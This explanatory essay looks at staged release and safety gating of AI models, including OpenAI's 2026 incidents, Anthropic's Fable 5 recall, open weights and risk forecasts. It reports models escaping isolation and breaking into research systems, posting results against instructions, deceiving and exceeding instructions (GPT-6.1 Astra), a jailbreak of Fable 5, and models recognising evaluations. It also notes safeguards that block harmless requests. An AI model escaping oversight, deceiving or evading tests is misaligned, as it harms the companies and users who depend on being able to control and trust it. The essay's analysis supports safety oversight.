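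| Open weights | What people do with a model that nobody controls | Nothing | The model itself |

### GPT-2

OpenAI tried a staged release in 2019 with GPT-2, a language model that could continue any text a user gave it. The company announced the model in February but published only the smallest version, with 124 million parameters, because it feared people would use the largest to produce spam and fake news. Versions with 355 million and 774 million parameters followed in May and August, and the full version, with 1.5 billion, came out in November.

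*Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) describes what OpenAI and its academic partners did in the meantime. Researchers at Cornell University asked people to rate the credibility of the model's writing out of 10. The 355-million version scored 6.07, the next one 6.72 and the largest 6.91. The last step added much less than the one before it, which suggested that the full model would be only slightly more persuasive than the version anybody could already download. OpenAI had also built a detector that recognised about 95% of the largest model's text, and had found no strong evidence of misuse, though this last finding is weak because a competent propagandist would try to avoid notice.

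Withholding the full model protected very little after August, when two computer science graduates from Brown University published their own copy, made with about $50,000 worth of computing.

OpenAI couldn't have reversed any of these four steps, because it published a model's weights each time. Releasing the models from smallest to largest was reasonable because the smaller ones were similar enough to the larger ones to provide evidence about them.

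### Risks before release

Unlike GPT-2, which could only write text, models in 2026 can use software and work alone for days, so they can cause harm while only employees have access. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model that sometimes worked around restrictions on what it could reach while some employees were using it under monitoring. OpenAI's tests had not predicted this. The company paused access, built new tests from the failures, trained the model to remember instructions for longer, and added a monitor that reviews a whole sequence of actions instead of each one alone.

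OpenAI then replayed some of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions. OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be minor and restored limited access. The replay is good evidence that the safeguards work on failures OpenAI already knew about, but weaker evidence that they work on new ones.

OpenAI could not fully undo one of the failures. The model had worked on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. Employees had told it to report its results internally, but it also posted them on the contest's public page. OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other contestants had already seen the new training method, and six later record-breaking entries cite it. This method was harmless, but dangerous knowledge would have spread in the same way.

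A more serious incident followed in July 2026. According to a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), OpenAI's models got past the controls that kept them off the internet during an internal test of hacking skills. They broke into parts of the company's research systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI had no plans to release the main model involved. A company commits itself to risks of this kind when it trains or tests a model, so a careful decision about release comes too late to prevent them.

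OpenAI tightened its rules and set them out in November in *Managing frontier AI risk*, which covers research, internal deployment and external deployment. According to 日本時事新聞, a model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before each new stage. During research, OpenAI relies mostly on isolation, because it doesn't yet trust a model's training to prevent harm. Once employees use the model for ordinary work, it can reach the internet, internal messages and the company's source code, so isolation offers little protection. OpenAI then relies more on monitoring and on alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. Public release adds the risk of deliberate misuse by outsiders. OpenAI also brings in outside testers before publicly releasing its most capable models.

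According to the document, OpenAI can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order, but someone has to give that order. On 20 September, a model in training found a fault in its isolation and sent questions to an outside chatbot. A monitor detected this within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but the work continued for two and a half hours. If people spent most of that time deciding what to do, a faster shutoff would have made little difference.

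### Anthropic's Mythos models

In April 2026 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, released Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations only. The model was so good at finding security flaws that Anthropic thought the software industry needed time to prepare (Willison, *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*, 2026). About 150 organisations received it, and by June they had reported more than 10,000 critical flaws in their own systems, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic launches powerful Fable 5 model publicly, while keeping Mythos restricted* (2026).

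Restricted access gave defenders a temporary head start. If open-weight models trailed Mythos Preview by the four to seven months that the AI Security Institute estimated, attackers would have been able to download a similar model starting sometime between August and November. Because only repairs protect anyone, the number of flaws repaired matters more than the number reported.

The preview could show how well the model helped defenders, but it was a poor test of misuse because Anthropic had chosen partners who were unlikely to misuse the model. To learn how well its safeguards worked against hostile users, the company had to rely on testers posing as hostile users or give real ones access.

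Anthropic opened access on 9 June with two versions of one underlying model. Claude Fable 5 was for everyone, and Claude Mythos 5, with some safeguards lifted, was for the existing partners. According to Anthropic's launch announcement, separate AI systems called classifiers check what users ask Fable 5. If a request seems to concern hacking, biology or chemistry, a weaker model answers instead. The classifiers also look for distillation, in which someone collects a model's answers in bulk to train another model. Anthropic could cut off a user it caught doing this, but it couldn't recall a model already trained on the answers.

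Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) notes that Anthropic released a public version less than three months after it had considered no existing safeguards sufficient. Anthropic writes that it wanted to release the model as soon as it safely could, "even at the cost of overly broad safeguards". So it blocked many harmless requests in order to release the model earlier. This is a sensible trade if the safeguards work, because filters are easy to loosen later.

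The restricted stage continued after the public one began. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the arrangement in November, under which everyone can use Fable and organisations doing security or biomedical research can apply for Mythos. A developer can therefore keep a model's most dangerous abilities at the partner stage indefinitely while releasing the rest more widely.

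### The recall of June 2026

Three days after the launch, the US government barred foreign nationals from using either model. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality, so it suspended both for everybody. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), researchers at Amazon had found a jailbreak, meaning a way around a model's safeguards, that got Fable 5 to identify some software flaws and, in one case, to show how an attacker could exploit one. Anthropic trained a classifier that blocks this method more than 99% of the time but also flags more harmless requests. The government lifted its order, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July, 19 days after the suspension.

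The episode shows that a company can withdraw a public model very quickly. But users kept the answers they already had, and some had begun to depend on the model. In early testing, the payments company Stripe had used Fable 5 to complete a software change in one day that would have taken a team more than two months. A business that hires and sets deadlines around that speed will find it hard to go back to slower work.

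Anthropic objected in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) to "recalling a commercial model deployed to hundreds of millions of people" over a narrow jailbreak. The number of users had become an argument against stopping, which is how lock-in develops. Anthropic had a better argument based on its test results. It reports that much weaker models could find the same flaws, and that every model it tested could produce the same demonstration. If so, the jailbreak gave attackers nothing new. Anthropic had a stake in the results of these tests, though government researchers did agree that the safeguards were extraordinarily strong.

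### GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but cancelled the release in late September. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that people expected the model to be much better than its predecessor at working without human help. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it had shown what the company considered high levels of deception and was willing to go beyond its instructions without checking back (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*).

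The company blocked GPT-6.1 Astra at a stage gate even though doing so lost it a product. Nobody will find out what the model would have done in public use, so nobody can say whether blocking it was right. Suppose a company reviews 20 models, blocks four, and later sees serious harm from one of the 16 it released. It has learned that at least one approval was a mistake, but it has learned nothing about whether the four refusals were right. So over time a company gathers evidence that its gates are too loose but hardly any that they are too strict.

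Forecasts of test results avoid this problem. Before testing begins, a panel could estimate how often the model will deceive its users in the tests. That question resolves within weeks, whether or not the company releases the model.

### Open weights

Anyone who downloads open weights can run the model privately and train it further, which can remove its safeguards. No company can monitor this use, and classifiers added later won't apply to the downloaded copies. If the model's weights had been open, neither the June recall nor the repair that followed would have been possible.

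Before OpenAI published its gpt-oss models in August 2025, it tried to estimate the worst that could happen if it did (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, 2025). The researchers trained the larger model to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking, as a skilled and well-funded adversary might. They compared it with the best open-weight models of the time and with o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company rated below its "High" danger threshold. The altered model did worse than o3 in both fields. It may have been slightly better at biology than the other open models, but it didn't substantially advance what open models could do. This result contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish.

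The study addresses the right question, because the danger lies in what people can turn the model into. But its answer is a forecast. OpenAI's researchers tested what they could achieve with the methods of 2025, and the weights will still be available to people with the methods of 2030, so the worst case they measured is closer to a minimum estimate of the danger.

Assessing a model's marginal risk means comparing it with what people can already get. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, argue that this is the correct comparison and find that most existing research is insufficient to make it. One difficulty is that small increases in risk compound. If each new open model is 10% more dangerous than the best one before it, the tenth is 2.6 times as dangerous as the starting point, even though no single release looked important.

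Supporters of openness argue that outside researchers can examine an open model without asking its developer's permission, and that users can keep private data on their own machines. They could also point to June 2026, when people who relied on Fable 5 lost access overnight while people with downloaded models kept theirs. Because nobody can recall an open model, supporters see openness as protection against companies and governments that might misuse the power to do so. Opponents reply that it also protects criminals. Whether it is good on balance that a model can't be recalled depends on what the model can do.

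A company can also host a model first and publish it later. Suppose publication would bring users $100 million more than hosted access, including $25 million in the first year. There is a 5% chance that the model has a hidden ability that would do $1 billion of damage once anyone could copy it. A year of hosted use would expose that ability four times in five, and the company would then never publish. Let m be the share of the damage that withholding the model would prevent, because criminals couldn't get the same ability elsewhere. In millions of dollars, and with m above about 0.08, the options are worth

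- publishing now: 100 − 50m
- hosting for a year first: 0.96 × 75 − 10m = 72 − 10m

The 0.96 is the chance that the year reveals nothing, and the 10m comes from the 1% chance that the ability exists and stays hidden. Hosting first is better if m is above 0.7. These figures are invented, but many disputes about open weights are over the value of m. Two people who agree about the model can still disagree about m because it depends on what other developers will publish.

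### What expert panels have added

In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* (2025), 46 specialists in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters estimated the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. The median specialist estimated 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI matched a top team of virologists on a test of practical laboratory problems. That second estimate fell to 0.4% with safeguards on AI models and compulsory screening of orders for synthetic DNA.

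The two measures would therefore remove 1.1 of the 1.2 percentage points that AI added. But safeguards on a model depend on someone keeping control of it, so if the weights were released openly, only the screening would remain dependable.

Most participants expected AI to reach that level after 2030. Researchers ran the test and found that o3 had reached it by April 2025, a few months after the survey, so the panel's conditional forecast of a 1.5% annual risk already applied. The error about timing doesn't show that the 1.5% is wrong. Events are unlikely to show soon whether it is right, because even at that risk there would be an 86% chance of ten years without such an epidemic.

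The panel's answer is also in tension with OpenAI's study. OpenAI used o3 as a reassuring comparison because it was below the company's threshold, yet o3 met the condition under which the median specialist's estimate rose fivefold. The two judgments could both be defensible, because a test score isn't the same as the ability to cause an epidemic. But if a government heard only one of them, its impression of what was safe to publish would depend heavily on which one it heard.

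Other researchers have tried to connect test scores to harm more systematically. Murray and colleagues ran a pilot study, *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025), in which they gave experts information about Cybench, the test of hacking skills, and asked for probabilities in a model of a cyberattack. Barrett and colleagues extended the approach to nine kinds of attack in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025). They asked how an AI with a given score would change the number of attackers, how often each one attacks, the chance of success and the damage done. A computer then combined the answers many times to produce a range of estimates.

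Breaking a risk into parts shows where experts disagree and lets us check some parts against records of real attacks. But the uncertainty in each part multiplies. If an AI makes each of the four factors 1.5 times as large, the expected damage becomes about five times as large. If the experts can say only that an AI will multiply each factor by between 1 and 2, the expected damage could be anywhere from unchanged to 16 times as large. Barrett and colleagues used simulated experts alongside human ones, and the simulated experts may not add independent evidence.

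### Models that recognise tests

A model that can tell when it is being tested might behave well only during tests. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham and colleagues (2025) gave models records of tests and of real use and asked which were which. The best model scored 0.83 and people scored 0.92, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. AI has advanced a great deal since then.

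Suppose a new model has a 10% chance of being dangerously deceptive, and an honest model passes the alignment tests 95% of the time. If a deceptive model passes only 20% of the time, a pass lowers the chance of deception to 2.3%. If it recognises the tests and passes 90% of the time, a pass lowers that chance only to 9.5%. A failure is still informative, because recognising a test would help a model hide a fault but would be unlikely to make it show one it doesn't have. The finding against GPT-6.1 Astra is therefore more reliable than a clean result would have been.

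OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) discusses how a model's awareness of being tested can undermine fixed sets of tests. OpenAI combines these tests with monitoring, simulated deployment and auditors' attempts to provoke bad behaviour. Monitoring real work addresses the problem well, because the model would be right to conclude that it isn't being tested. OpenAI discovered the failures of its long-running model this way, but monitoring reveals some faults only after the model has access to real systems.

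### Harms that appear only at scale

Small stages also miss rare events. Before launch, Anthropic offered outsiders rewards for finding a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of harmful abilities, and they found none in over 1,000 hours of testing. If people found one every 333 hours on average, there would be a 5% chance of finding none in that time. At that rate, 500 attackers who each tried for two hours a day would find about three a day. Anthropic counts thousands of hours of testing by all parties, which points to a lower rate, but real attackers can soon spend more hours than any such total.

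The company aims to make such jailbreaks slow and costly enough to catch before anyone uses them widely, and it keeps records of all use for 30 days to help catch them. It doesn't claim to have ruled them out. This approach is reasonable for attacks that leave a pattern, but it would do less against a single request that caused great harm.

Other harms depend on how many people use a model. A fault that hurts one user in a million has a 1% chance of appearing among 10,000 testers, but would hurt 200 people among 200 million. Widening access gradually would expose the fault while the number of people hurt was still small. But if thousands of companies let the same model write their software, one shared mistake could make them all fail at once, and a trial in 150 organisations couldn't show that.

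Widening access gradually helps only if somebody studies the results before each step. Anthropic phased in Fable 5 for its subscribers, but the steps depended on its computing capacity, not on evidence about harm.

### Competition and self-judged gates

The pace of releases leaves little time for slow harms to appear. In September 2026 OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra and two other GPT-6 models, and it planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. A harm that takes six months of use to develop can't appear in that time. A company that waits longer may lose customers without making the world much safer, because the most optimistic developer decides when an ability becomes public, as in the unilateralist's curse.

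After the July incident, OpenAI interrupted part of its latest model's training for two weeks and put its largest planned training run on hold. It halted the training and testing of its most capable models again from 20 September to 1 October. These pauses show that delay is possible despite competition, though all of them followed an incident or a warning about a model's abilities. OpenAI has also called for international standards on when development should slow down or stop. If competitors had to wait as well, each company would lose less by waiting.

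The people who decide whether a model can be released work for the company that gains from releasing it. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its rules for models' dangerous abilities, an internal safety group makes recommendations, the company's leaders can approve or reject them, and a board committee oversees those decisions. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that in August 2026 the company was preparing a new version of the framework. Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that Astra was the company's first model to reach the "Critical" level for hacking. The old rules may well have needed tightening after July, but criteria that change while a model is approaching them can't serve the purpose of criteria fixed in advance.

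Developers can answer that they know their models best, and that they are bringing outsiders in. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announces that Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, four organisations that study AI models, will assess its alignment work and safeguards from inside the company. Its protocols cover disputes, conflicts of interest and publication. The arrangement should make it harder to hide a bad result, but it doesn't give the assessors the power to stop a release.

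A government has that power, but the June recall shows that it can also act on weak evidence. Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a legal process with clear rules. It has proposed scoring jailbreaks on how much ability they add beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack they help with, how easily someone can turn them into an attack and how easy they are to find. If Anthropic's tests were right, the Amazon method would have scored very low for added ability. With a scale and threshold agreed before the launch, forecasters could have estimated the chance that a jailbreak of Fable 5 would cross the threshold within a month.
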